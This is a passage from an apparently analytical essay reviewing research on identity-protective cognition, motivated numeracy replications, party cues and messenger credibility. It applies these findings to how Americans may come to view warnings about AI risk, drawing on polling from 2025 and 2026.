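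They sorted people by worldview, using two scales that draw on the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas. Twelve statements placed each person between hierarchy and egalitarianism. One was that many of society's problems come from the decline of the family in which the man works and the woman stays at home. Another 18 statements placed each person between individualism and communitarianism, including one that society works best when it leaves people responsible for their own lives. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement on a four-point scale. Together, the two scores place a person on a map whose four corners are the combinations of these worldviews.

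Hierarchical individualists tend to be conservative and egalitarian communitarians tend to be liberal, though people with strong worldviews are often only mild partisans. On environmental questions, hierarchical individualists usually see less danger than others do, because admitting the danger would invite regulation of business. Kahan and colleagues expected them to see more danger in the HPV vaccine, since a compulsory programme intrudes on private choice and could seem to condone sex among teenagers. But the hierarchy scale asks about the roles of men and women, so some of its correlation with views on vaccinating girls probably comes from this overlap in subject.

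One group of 254 people gave their opinion of the vaccine without reading any arguments. Another 252 first read an argument for universal vaccination and an argument against it, both from unnamed policy experts. The other 1,032 read the same two arguments, each presented with a photograph of a fictional professor and a list of his books. Kahan and colleagues had tested faces and book titles on other people until they had four white men who were reliably placed in the four corners of the worldview map. The hierarchical individualist had supposedly written *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, and the egalitarian communitarian *People Before Profit!* A computer could match any professor with either argument.

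Everyone rated the vaccine on a scale from 1 to 4, where a higher score means more risk and less benefit.

| What respondents saw | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, no professors | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| A like-minded professor making the expected argument, an opposite one making the other | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
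| The same professors with their arguments swapped | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Two professors equally close to the respondent in values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

The two groups disagreed most when the professors took the positions their book titles suggested, and hardly at all when the professors swapped positions. The swap narrowed the gap by 0.67 points, with a margin of error of nearly half a point, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

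These scores are predictions from a statistical model, not averages of the people who saw each pairing. Worldview and the match with the professors together explained only 7% of the variation in people's ratings of the vaccine. Kahan and colleagues tested the professors in August 2007, four months after the other two groups, which makes comparisons between the top two rows and the rest less reliable. Comparisons among the bottom three rows don't have that problem.

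The experiment is good evidence that shared values make a messenger more persuasive, but it doesn't show that people were protecting an identity. A listener may think someone with similar values is better at judging what matters, or less likely to mislead them. Kahan and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show how or why shared values affect credibility.

### Who counts as an expert

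In the vaccine study, the professors' values were obvious and their credentials hardly mattered. Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman emphasized credentials instead in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011). They showed about 1,500 Americans an invented scientist with a doctorate from a leading university and membership in the National Academy of Sciences, and varied what he had concluded. When he wrote that humans are dangerously warming the planet, 88% of egalitarian communitarians called him a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. When he wrote that the evidence was too weak to say so, hierarchical individualists were more willing than egalitarian communitarians to accept his expertise. Nuclear waste and concealed handguns produced similar splits.

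If people decide who is an expert in this way, both sides can sincerely believe that most experts agree with them, because each side leaves out the other's scientists. A campaigner who cites a list of eminent signatories would then persuade only people who already share the signatories' view.

Većkalov and colleagues' 27-country experiment gives some reason to doubt that identity-protective cognition is this strong. Right-leaning participants could have dismissed the 97% of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing climate change as not real experts, but their estimates of the consensus rose more than other participants' did.

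### Gun bans and skin cream

Kahan claims that identity-protective cognition is stronger in people who are good at reasoning. If people reason in order to fit in with their group, good reasoners will be better at defending its position, so those on the left and right should disagree more than other people do. Many commentators had instead assumed that the public argues about climate or nuclear power because it understands too little science or relies too much on gut feeling, in which case good reasoners should disagree less.

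To find out, Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, which measures skill with numbers and the habit of thinking them through. They then asked everyone to interpret one small table. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, who reused the problem, give the numbers for one of its versions:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
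|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Did the ban make crime more likely to rise or to fall? At a glance it looks harmful. Crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban and fell in only 75, and 223 is also more than the 107 cities without a ban where crime rose. Both comparisons ignore the fact that far more cities in the table had a ban. The right approach is to compare proportions:

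- with a ban, crime rose in 223 ÷ (223 + 75) = 75% of cities
- without a ban, crime rose in 107 ÷ (107 + 21) = 84% of cities

So the cities with a ban did better. Other participants saw the same four numbers with the column headings swapped, so the ban looked helpful at a glance but harmful on a proper reading. The remaining participants saw the numbers presented as results for a nonpolitical subject, a skin cream that might improve or worsen a rash.

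Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. In the skin cream versions, 75% of those who had scored seven or more on the numeracy test got it right, and politics made no difference. In the gun versions, only 57% of participants with scores that high got it right.

Politics accounted for much of that drop. Among highly numerate people, those whose side the correct answer supported were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose side it contradicted. Among less numerate people, the difference was 25 points. High numeracy raised a liberal Democrat's chance of a correct answer by 32 points when the table supported the ban, but by 11 points when it counted against the ban, an increase that could be due to chance. For conservative Republicans, high numeracy raised the chance by 21 points when the table counted against the ban and by 3 points when it supported the ban.

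Kahan and colleagues think able participants did the arithmetic only when they disliked the quick answer. For example, a liberal accountant who saw 223 cities with more crime would suspect a trick and work out the percentages, while her conservative colleague would accept the quick answer. If the headings were swapped, the conservative would work out the percentages instead.

The most important comparison is between the 45 points and the 25. That 20-point difference has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. Unexpectedly, participants of average politics and numeracy were about 26 points more likely to find the correct answer when it counted against the ban. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people across the political range expected a ban not to work. If so, people's existing beliefs about guns affected how they read the table,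 whichever group they belonged to.

### The replications

Other researchers have repeatedly failed to find the extra division among skilled reasoners. Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017) found that people read the data in a politically slanted way, but that more numerate people were not more slanted. In an email reproduced in the blog post *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan pointed out that the new study differed from his in its number of participants and their spread of numeracy and political views, and he thought it misleading to say that it had failed to replicate his. A guest post on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project (2017) also discussed whether the study was a convincing replication.

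The objection is serious because an effect that appears only among highly numerate partisans is hard to detect in a sample with few of them.

Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, reused the original design and registered their analysis in advance. Later researchers classify the result differently. Some call it a failure to replicate, Yu and Opfer describe its findings as inconsistent, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list it among the mixed results.

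Stagnaro and colleagues count one success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results among all independent attempts to reproduce the effect. These counts depend on the definition of success. For example, they class a Western European study of immigration policy as a failure. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), an early report on that work with 746 participants, reported reproducing the effect, though without finding that highly numerate people were more polarised.

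Stagnaro and colleagues designed an experiment to answer Kahan's complaint about samples. They used a panel that represents the American population, and one of the original researchers agreed beforehand that it was representative enough. The study had 2,355 participants, twice as many as Kahan's. They used his numbers across five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

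The same increase in numeracy raised the chance of a correct reading by 11 percentage points whether or not people liked the answer. On gun control, the original subject, politics made a 19-point difference among less numerate people and a 2-point difference among the more numerate. This is the opposite of Kahan's pattern, although the contrast could be due to chance. The results somewhat resembled Kahan's pattern only on taxes, and there too the effect was not statistically significant.

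Across the five subjects, however, people were 9 points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their side. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) found no such effect in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*. They gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine, all bitterly political at the time, and Democrats and Republicans did equally well on every one.

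Yu and Opfer tested 1,000 Americans and found Kahan's effect when they sorted people by their prior views on gun control, but not when they sorted them by party and ideology. The sample is weak, with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans, and Yu and Opfer registered their plan only after analysing the first 429 participants. They also showed the same data as shaded lines, which made the proportions visible, and accuracy was 75% higher than with the table for both welcome and unwelcome results. Much of what looks like bias in this task may come from how hard the table is to read.

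There is little reason to think that clever or well-informed people are especially likely to distort evidence about AI to suit their side. The evidence better supports a smaller claim, that people of any ability interpret some political data slightly more accurately when they like the result.

### Loyalty or prior belief

Even the smaller claim may not involve loyalty. The liberal accountant who checks the percentages could be defending her standing among liberals, or she could be checking them because they surprised her. A diner who expects a $40 bill will go through it line by line if it comes to $90, but will pay without looking if it comes to $41. Liberals mostly believe that gun control reduces crime and conservatives mostly believe that it doesn't, so each side would check different tables even if nobody cared what their friends thought.

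Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand challenged Kahan's work in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021). They argued that the standard experiments confuse membership of a political group with the factual beliefs its members already hold. In three studies, they measured those beliefs and controlled for them statistically. Group membership still had an effect of its own, but the effect wasn't larger among better reasoners. Prior beliefs, however, fairly consistently had a greater influence on better reasoners.

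Stagnaro and colleagues also controlled for prior belief, and the effect of political identity fell only from about 9 points to 8. This is the best evidence in this literature that prior belief doesn't explain the whole effect. It isn't conclusive, because a short question about someone's opinion captures only part of what they believe about guns or taxes, and the part it misses will look like an effect of identity.

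James Druckman and Mary McGrath argue in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019) that people who want only to be accurate can still react to the same evidence in opposite ways if they trust different sources. A conservative who rejects what a climate scientist says may be protecting an identity or may sincerely think climate scientists are unreliable, and the usual experiments produce the same data either way.

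Hahn and colleagues' account allows a listener to judge a scientist partly by how likely the conclusion seems. Careful people with different starting beliefs would therefore be expected to produce some of the gap between the 88% and the 23% in the 2011 experiment. The experiment can't show how much, because it didn't record how sure people were to begin with.

A widening gap between two people's beliefs doesn't prove that either is biased. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and another at 30%, and both hear a warning that they consider four times as likely to be given if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the first should move to 17% and the second to 63%. The gap grows from 25 percentage points to 46, although both gave the warning the same weight.

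Kahan's answer, in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, also starts from Bayes' theorem, which doesn't determine how strong a new piece of evidence is. Kahan argues that people should judge that strength by standards independent of which conclusion suits their group. Someone who accepts a scientist's credentials only when the scientist's conclusion is welcome fails to do this. In his account, group loyalty also helps explain why members share the same prior beliefs, so controlling for those beliefs could remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

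Both points have some merit, although Kahan's standard for judging sources is stricter than the theorem requires. If loyalty shaped people's opinions when they first formed them years ago, an 11-minute experiment can't show that.

The difference matters a good deal to anyone giving a warning. Better evidence and better messengers can overcome prior belief and distrust, though slowly. Identity protection would be harder to overcome, because a trusted messenger who delivered the unwelcome news would lose the listener's trust.

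### Moving in the same direction

In the survey experiments that the political scientist Alexander Coppock collected for *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), information usually moved opposing groups in the same direction and by similar amounts, so groups that began far apart remained about as far apart. Coppock argues that the most pessimistic version of Kahan's theory hardly ever holds. In that version, Republicans and Democrats who read the same evidence for a policy each accept what they like, reject the rest and become more extreme.

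The vaccine study partly fits this description, although Kahan and colleagues presented it as evidence of polarisation. Reading the two unattributed arguments made both groups more worried, even though one argument favoured the vaccine. Worry rose by 0.71 points among hierarchical individualists and by 0.30 among egalitarian communitarians. Coppock's account doesn't predict this difference in size, but both groups moved in the same direction.

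Parallel movement is compatible with some identity protection, because conservatives could move towards a conclusion they dislike and still move less than the evidence warrants. But it is strong evidence against the idea that a warning about AI will backfire with half the country. A warning that persuades some Democrats will probably persuade some Republicans too, and leave any gap between the parties roughly the same.

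### What the theory predicts about AI

Kahan's theory predicts that while no position on AI risk marks people as members of a group, loyalty will have little effect on whether they believe warnings about AI, much as with news about antibiotics. Once a position does mark membership, the same warnings should begin to divide people, and new evidence should do less to bring them together. Eom and colleagues found nearly identical levels of concern among Democrats and Republicans in October 2025, which suggests that AI had not reached that stage by then.

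According to the theory, even a threat of extinction would give people only slightly more reason to form accurate beliefs. If a voter values their own life at $10 million and still has one chance in ten million of tipping the decision, a mistaken belief about AI costs them a dollar on average. That is ten times the figure for the climate policy, but still less than they would lose by arguing with friends.

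The theory doesn't predict which side would end up worried about AI. Hierarchical individualists usually play down dangers that might lead to regulation of industry, so they might play down the dangers of AI. But they feared the HPV vaccine because they saw it as something the authorities were forcing on families, and people could come to see AI that way too. Who takes up the issue first may matter more than anything the worldview scales measure.

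The history of the HPV vaccine shows how a technical question can become tied to group identity. Kahan and Landrum (2017) trace the controversy largely to a series of decisions by the manufacturer, Merck, which had conspicuously financed the campaign for compulsory vaccination. When Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, ordered vaccination for schoolgirls in 2007, it briefly seemed that an unexpected messenger might calm conservative opposition. Then it emerged that Merck had contributed to Perry's re-election campaign, and the Texas legislature overturned the order.

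Like Merck, AI companies are asking for rules about a product they sell, but Merck was vouching for its product, while Amodei and Altman have been warning about theirs. Perry's case is a caution to any campaign that recruits surprising allies, because listeners who later learn about an ally's funding could become more suspicious than if they had never heard from him.

Kahan and colleagues advised against arranging for advocates to say the opposite of what their audience expects, partly because people would notice the manipulation. They preferred sincere advocates with varied values on both sides of a debate. In the experiment, the gap was 0.50 when the professors were equally close to the respondent, compared with 0.83 for the expected line-up. Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, adds that correct information isn't enough once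 a belief has become a sign of group membership, and that it is better to keep facts from becoming tied to group identities in the first place. If that is right, public discussion of AI is easiest to protect before the parties have settled into positions.

### Telling loyalty from distrust

A conservative who ignores Amodei's warning may be protecting an identity or may just distrust AI executives. Researchers can test which by changing the messenger or removing it. A listener who only distrusts executives should respond to the same warning from a scientist he trusts, or to an unattributed table of AI accidents, whereas one who is protecting an identity should resist the table too and think less of the scientist for giving the warning.

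The Engagious focus groups provide a rough version of this comparison. Conservatives were unmoved by the executives' warnings but responded to the account of the Hugging Face attack. If the conclusion that AI is dangerous were unwelcome to conservatives as such, the account should not have moved them either. This is weak evidence against identity-protective cognition, because much else in the script had also changed.

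A listener convinced that AI is harmless would resist both the executive and the table without thinking of his group. To rule that out, researchers would have to create the group meaning themselves. They could first record what people believe about AI and whom they trust, then tell a random half that worry about AI has become typical of the other party. Everyone would then interpret a table of AI accidents built like the gun table. Random assignment would make the two halves similar in their beliefs and trust, so if only the half told about the other party misread the alarming version, the group meaning must have caused the misreading.

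Honest doubt may also lead people to check an alarming table less carefully or more suspiciously. For someone who respects their own party's judgement, learning that the other side is worried about a danger is a reason to doubt it. Varying who sees the answers would help distinguish this doubt from a concern for standing within the party. People who care about their standing should slant their answers more when fellow party members will read them, whereas honest doubt should affect answers just as much in private.

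AI developers might also engage in identity-protective cognition. Kahan (2015) considers whether scientists do, and notes decades of sociological research finding that institutional loyalties and favoured theories influence what scientists observe. That research is about scientists in general. Developers' opinions also have different consequences for them than voters' opinions do. An engineer's opinion of AI risk may decide where they work and what they build, so a mistake could affect them seriously, but disagreeing with colleagues could lose them their job. Group loyalty could help explain why many of Anthropic's staff share their employer's worry about AI, but so could self-selection.

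An experiment registered in August 2026 does test a link between identity and opinions about AI. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, planned to recruit 600 to 800 people online and randomly assign them to reflect on an economic group they identify with, to reflect on a cultural group they identify with, or not to reflect on identity. Each participant then divides $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI, and answers questions about policy on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. Data collection was due to end on 1 November. The registry entry, which Wang last updated on 6 September, gives no results.

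The trial will reveal little about belief in AI risk. Participants say what they expect AI to do before they reflect on their identity, so the reflection can't change those answers, and the policy topics don't include catastrophe. The sample is also small for the question. The trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in how reflection affects two identity groups only if that difference is at least about half a standard deviation. By comparison, telling people about the scientific consensus shifted their own belief in human-caused climate change by a tenth of a standard deviation.

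Reminding people of a group also differs from telling them what the group thinks. If a factory worker reflects on other factory workers and then gives more money to job retraining, she may be thinking about her wages rather than acting out of loyalty to the group. If reflection changes nothing, the result is still consistent with Kahan's theory, because members of a group with no settled position on AI have no group position to defend.

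## Party leaders, clergy and other messengers from one's own side

A group with no settled position on AI can quickly adopt one if its leader announces it. A party cue is information about where a party or its leader stands, which a voter can use in place of arguments. For example, someone who has never thought about whether Congress should audit the Federal Reserve can pick a side without knowing what an audit would involve, after learning that Donald Trump is in favour and Barack Obama is against.

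### What a party label can do

The most dramatic demonstration is a welfare experiment in *Party Over Policy* (2003), by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen. He chose students with firm views, 48 liberals who favoured welfare and 31 conservatives who generally opposed it, and told them he was studying memory for current events. Each read what looked like a newspaper report about a state welfare plan. One version described a plan more generous than any real programme, offering a family with one child almost $800 a month, full medical insurance and two years of college tuition. The other described a plan harsher than any real programme, with $250 a month and a lifetime limit of 18 months. Each version said either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse.

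The students then rated their own support from 1 to 7:

| | Own party in favour | Own party against |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal students | 5.46 | 3.15 |
| Conservative students | 5.49 | 2.69 |

Liberals supported even the harsh plan if Democrats did, and conservatives supported even the lavish one if Republicans did. The students either didn't notice their party's influence or wouldn't admit it. When Cohen asked what had shaped their opinion, they rated the influence of the plan's details at 5.7 out of 7 and that of the typical Democrat's or Republican's views at 3.3.

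Cohen thinks a cue works by changing what people think the policy is. A Republican who hears that other Republicans support a job training scheme will see it as helping people to help themselves, but might otherwise have seen it as government spending. In a later experiment, Cohen found that students who knew their party's position assumed different facts about the plan and saw different values at stake in it.

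Cues usually move opinion much less than this. In January 2021, Tappin and Hewitt showed Americans where Trump and Obama stood on five real issues, including the Federal Reserve audit (*Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*). Learning these positions moved respondents about half a point towards their own side on a seven-point scale. Cohen's students moved by 2.3 to 2.8 points, roughly five times as far.

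Several things could explain the difference. Cohen's plan was fictional, so nobody had an earlier opinion of it, and the voting figures were lopsided. The report also quoted politicians' reasons, so the students received a little argument along with the cue. He analysed only 72 students, about nine for each combination of plan, party and ideology. Some of Tappin and Hewitt's respondents presumably already knew what Trump and Obama thought. Even their estimate of half a point may be too high for an average issue, because they deliberately chose issues on which cues had worked before.

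About half of the cue's effect remained three days later. It was no weaker among people who had given no opinion in the first survey and so had no earlier answer to repeat. People seem to learn something from a cue, though perhaps less durably than from an argument. Tappin and Hewitt cite experiments in which newspaper opinion pieces kept about half their effect for up to a month.

It is hard to tell whether a Republican who agrees with a Republican leader is following the leader or is simply conservative. Trump has taken both liberal and conservative positions, so Barber and Pope, in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), tried to separate the two explanations by telling people about real statements of each kind. The people most likely to follow Trump in either direction were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics.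 Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty motivates opinion more than ideological principle does. That may be too strong for the people who knew little about politics, since a voter who knows little about a policy and trusts Trump's judgement has a good reason to go along with him.

Party cues also seem to move people less on issues they consider important, the subject of *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*. Few voters know much about AI policy, and few rank AI among their top issues, so party cues seem likely to influence their views on it.

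### Does loyalty shut out arguments?

Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested whether voters can follow a leader and still listen to the other side. Rand and Tappin describe the experiment in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* In September 2021, the team surveyed more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden. Each respondent gave an opinion on five of 24 issues, such as tariffs, the death penalty and foreign aid. Before answering, respondents saw their leader's position, an argument against it, both or neither.

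For instance, some Trump voters read that a 2014 Senate report had found that techniques such as waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence, and some learned that Trump approved of waterboarding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for waterboarding averages 4.5 out of 7 among Trump voters who read nothing, 4.0 among those who read the argument and 5.0 among those who learn Trump's view. If people weigh the argument and Trump's view separately, support among those who get both should average 4.5, because the argument still lowers it by half a point. If loyalty makes them dismiss the argument, support should stay close to 5.0.

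The results looked like the first case. The cue moved people towards their leader's position, but the argument moved them by a similar amount whether or not they knew the leader disagreed with it. This held across a wide range of issues and demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the data and got the same result, but did not repeat the experiment with new people.

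This is encouraging for anyone trying to persuade people whose party leader disagrees. If it carries over to AI, Trump could make Republicans less worried while leaving them open to evidence. But the respondents saw only the leader's position. According to *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), real cues often come with justifications and talking points from partisan media. A Republican who hears Trump dismiss AI risk will probably also hear reasons to dismiss the people warning about it.

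The researchers go further and conclude that cues influence people because they contain useful information, not because of blind loyalty, but the experiment doesn't quite show that. A Trump voter could move half a point towards Trump out of pure loyalty, then half a point back because of the Senate report, and the averages would look the same. The experiment does count against the stronger form of identity-protective cognition, in which the leader's view stops people from taking in the argument at all.

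Learning about a policy appears to weaken party cues more than thinking harder does. In two large experiments, reported in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and McKay (2026) found that party cues had less influence on people who had read about the policy, but that getting people to think harder made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with dual-process theories, in which lack of effort is one of the main reasons people rely on a speaker's identity. It also suggests that explaining what a pause on AI would involve should reduce a party's influence more than asking people to think carefully. However, the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) cautions that some people may read policy details mainly for clues about where their group would stand.

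### When a leader breaks with the party

A leader's name matters most when the leader says something unexpected to supporters. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, separated the effect of the speaker from that of the speech. They took pro-immigrant and anti-immigrant excerpts from real speeches by both Obama and Trump, and hired an actor to record the same words. In the weeks around the 2020 election, more than 13,000 Democrats and Republicans heard a president, the actor or nothing. A president's voice alone didn't change views on immigration, which the study tested by having others hear Obama or Trump pardon a Thanksgiving turkey.

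The presidents' speeches moved beliefs about immigration by roughly 2% to 8% in the direction of the speech. An actor delivering the same speeches moved beliefs almost as much, so in nearly every case most of the effect came from the words. Trump's voice added to the effect only when he gave a pro-immigrant speech to Republicans, and Obama's only when he gave an anti-immigrant speech to Democrats. In those cases the speaker accounted for 44% to 60% of the movement. The speeches that went against a party's usual view narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 30%, and about half of that was due to the speakers.

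However, the survey introduced the actor's recordings as excerpts from a presidential speech, so everyone knew that some president had said these things, and many could presumably guess which one. The comparison may therefore understate the effect of adding a president's name to an unattributed message.

Afrouzi and colleagues explain the pattern by multiplying how surprising a message is from a particular speaker by how reliable the listener thinks that speaker is. A politician who says something predictable gives the listener almost no information. A surprising message gives more, but only to a listener who trusts the politician. Students in Cohen's study showed a similar pattern, although he had not predicted it. When Republicans were the backers, the students rated the generous plan 4.94 and the harsh plan 3.70. When Democrats were the backers, they rated the harsh plan higher, at 4.59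 against 3.88 for the generous plan, though that difference could be due to chance.

### Republicans on climate change

Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, varied who corrected false claims about the climate and found the same kind of advantage. A Republican who defended the science was more persuasive than a scientist, according to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*.

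People believed the Republican more regardless of their own party. An in-group effect alone can't explain this, because a Republican politician is an outsider to Democrats. The experiment isolates the effect of the messenger, and the advantage it found belongs mostly to someone speaking against their own party's line. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?*, suggest this is because such a stance is rare for a Republican and politically risky. They give the example of Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman who lost a primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change.

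Inglis later took part in the best-known attempt to use such messengers outside a survey, a month-long campaign that showed online videos to Republicans in two competitive congressional districts. The other speakers included a retired Air Force general and Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian. In *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (2021), Matthew Goldberg and colleagues estimated from a sample of 1,600 people that the campaign raised Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, human-caused and harmful by several percentage points.

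That figure is valuable because nobody made these people pay attention, and many must have scrolled past. But it measures the effect of the whole campaign. Goldberg and colleagues didn't show any group of Republicans the same scripts delivered by Democrats or unknown actors, so the videos might have worked just as well with other speakers. Benegal and Scruggs did change the speaker, but in an artificial setting, so neither experiment shows how much of a real campaign's success comes from its choice of speakers.

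Other researchers have had less success. In *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions*, Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that both kinds of message had limited effects. *Endorsements vs. information* describes work with health authorities during the pandemic on messages about vaccines and masks. Endorsements from partisan figures often lowered people's willingness to be vaccinated, and Trump's endorsement divided the audience. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often helped and rarely divided people. However, Afrouzi and colleagues cite work by Larsen and colleagues (2022) in which a video of Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News raised vaccination rates.

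These results may be compatible. Trump was a surprising and trusted messenger to some Republicans, but Democrats distrusted him. A video will do well if it reaches mostly those Republicans, but it can do harm if it is shown to everybody. Similarly, a campaign that puts Steve Bannon in front of his own podcast listeners carries a different risk from one that puts him on national television.

Solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, is in some ways closer to AI than climate change or vaccines are, because it is a technology that most people have no fixed opinion about. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment that randomly varied the messenger's party. On scales from 0 to 10, a messenger from the respondent's own party did better than one from the other party by these amounts:

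| | Trust in the messenger | Support for solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | +1.03 (from 3.04 to 4.07) | +0.37 (from 3.48 to 3.85) |
| Democrats | +1.26 (from 4.51 to 5.77) | +0.41 (from 5.54 to 5.95) |

Support rose only about a third as much as trust did. Republicans also still trusted a Republican messenger less than Democrats did. Sharing a party helps, but it leaves a distrustful listener far from full trust. Without the same experiment using a warning about AI, 0.4 points out of 10 seems a more sensible guide to what an ordinary politician's party label might do than Cohen's 2.3 to 2.8 out of 7.

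### How partisan is AI risk?

Democrats and Republicans differ more about whom to trust with AI than about whether it is dangerous. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the September survey by Politico and Public First by whether respondents voted for Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares confidence in regulators and companies in 2024 and in February 2026, after Trump returned to office.

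| | Republicans or Trump voters | Democrats or Harris voters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is almost certain to destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | The Blaze |
| At least a moderate risk that it will | 61% | 72% | The Blaze |
| Pause development | 44% | 58% | The Blaze |
| Continue development | 40% | 28% | The Blaze |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI, 2024 | 70% | 54% | Pew |
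| The same, 2026 | 61% | 74% | Pew |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, 2024 | 60% | 59% | Pew |
| The same, 2026 | 53% | 65% | Pew |

The most frightened people are split evenly between Harris and Trump voters. Most of the 11-point gap in the second row comes from the "significant risk" answer, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose.

The gap on a pause is 14 points, three points wider than the gap on risk, but that difference means little if each camp had about 700 respondents, because each gap would then have a margin of error of about five points. The fourth row gives better evidence that policy divides the camps more than risk does. Harris voters preferred a pause to continued development by 30 points, and Trump voters by only 4. Some Trump voters evidently see a moderate risk of destruction and want to continue development anyway, perhaps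 because they think China would otherwise develop advanced AI first.

Local officials showed a similar pattern when AI was much newer to politics. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected officials in 2022 and another 500 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of most of AI's effects, such as surveillance and misinformation, but Democrats consistently supported regulation more. Between the two surveys, support for government regulation rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16.

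In Pew's surveys, Republicans were more doubtful than Democrats about government regulation of AI by 16 points in 2024, and Democrats were more doubtful by 13 points in 2026. The parties apparently swapped places because the president had changed and people were judging the administration that would do the regulating, not because their views about AI had reversed. A Democrat in 2026 could fear AI, want strict rules and have no confidence that Trump's officials would write good ones. The national figure barely reflects this shift, having gone from 62% to 67%.

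Views of AI companies have also split by party. Republicans and Democrats gave OpenAI almost the same score in the 2024 Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of company reputations. By May 2026, Axios reports, Republicans scored it 12 points higher than Democrats did. The gap also widened for Nvidia and Meta. Over the previous year, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI. Axios suggests that Trump's support for AI may be reassuring some of his voters, which fits the research on cues. But the companies' moves towards the administration could have had the same effect.

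Anthropic is the exception, with a one-point gap between the parties, although its refusal over surveillance and autonomous weapons had infuriated the administration. If Republicans simply took their view of each company from Trump, they should have rated Anthropic much lower than Democrats did. They may have followed him partway by not giving Anthropic the extra goodwill they gave OpenAI. Or they may have liked the refusal, as Republicans in the Slingshot Strategies interviews did.

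This evidence doesn't settle whether party differences over the danger itself are growing. Eom and colleagues found almost no gap in October 2025, when they asked about risk to society in general. The eleven-point gap in September 2026 is much larger, but it came from a question about the destruction of humanity and is between voters for two candidates, who are probably more partisan than everyone who leans towards a party.

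### Conflicting signals from the same side

Party cue experiments nearly always give each party one leader with one clear position. By September 2026, however, prominent Republicans had taken several positions on AI. Trump rejected Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, saying America should lead the AI race. Bannon joined Sanders at the Washington forum, where speakers demanded a much tougher response to AI. Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri, has called AI a threat. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, proposed an AI "bill of rights" for the state's citizens in December 2025.

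The left was more united but still engaged in party politics. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, said that AI "should not be a partisan issue". Common Dreams reports that in the same video he attacked Trump for calling concern about AI dangers a hoax, and accused him of letting technology investors do as they like in return for their support. Republican viewers would have heard the appeal to unity along with an attack on their own party's president.

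Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which people followed their party much less when they learned that it had taken its position because of lobbyists or campaign donors. Republicans will probably discount that accusation against their party when it comes from Van Hollen, who has an obvious motive to make it, but it could do more damage coming from Bannon.

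Research on surprising messengers also suggests that some of these figures will persuade fewer people than their fame implies. Sanders told the forum that a handful of the richest people in the world were making virtually all the decisions about AI in pursuit of more wealth and power. He has said the same about many industries, so a listener learns little about AI in particular. A warning from a Republican known for opposing regulation would be more informative to Republicans, and a reversal by Trump would be the most informative.

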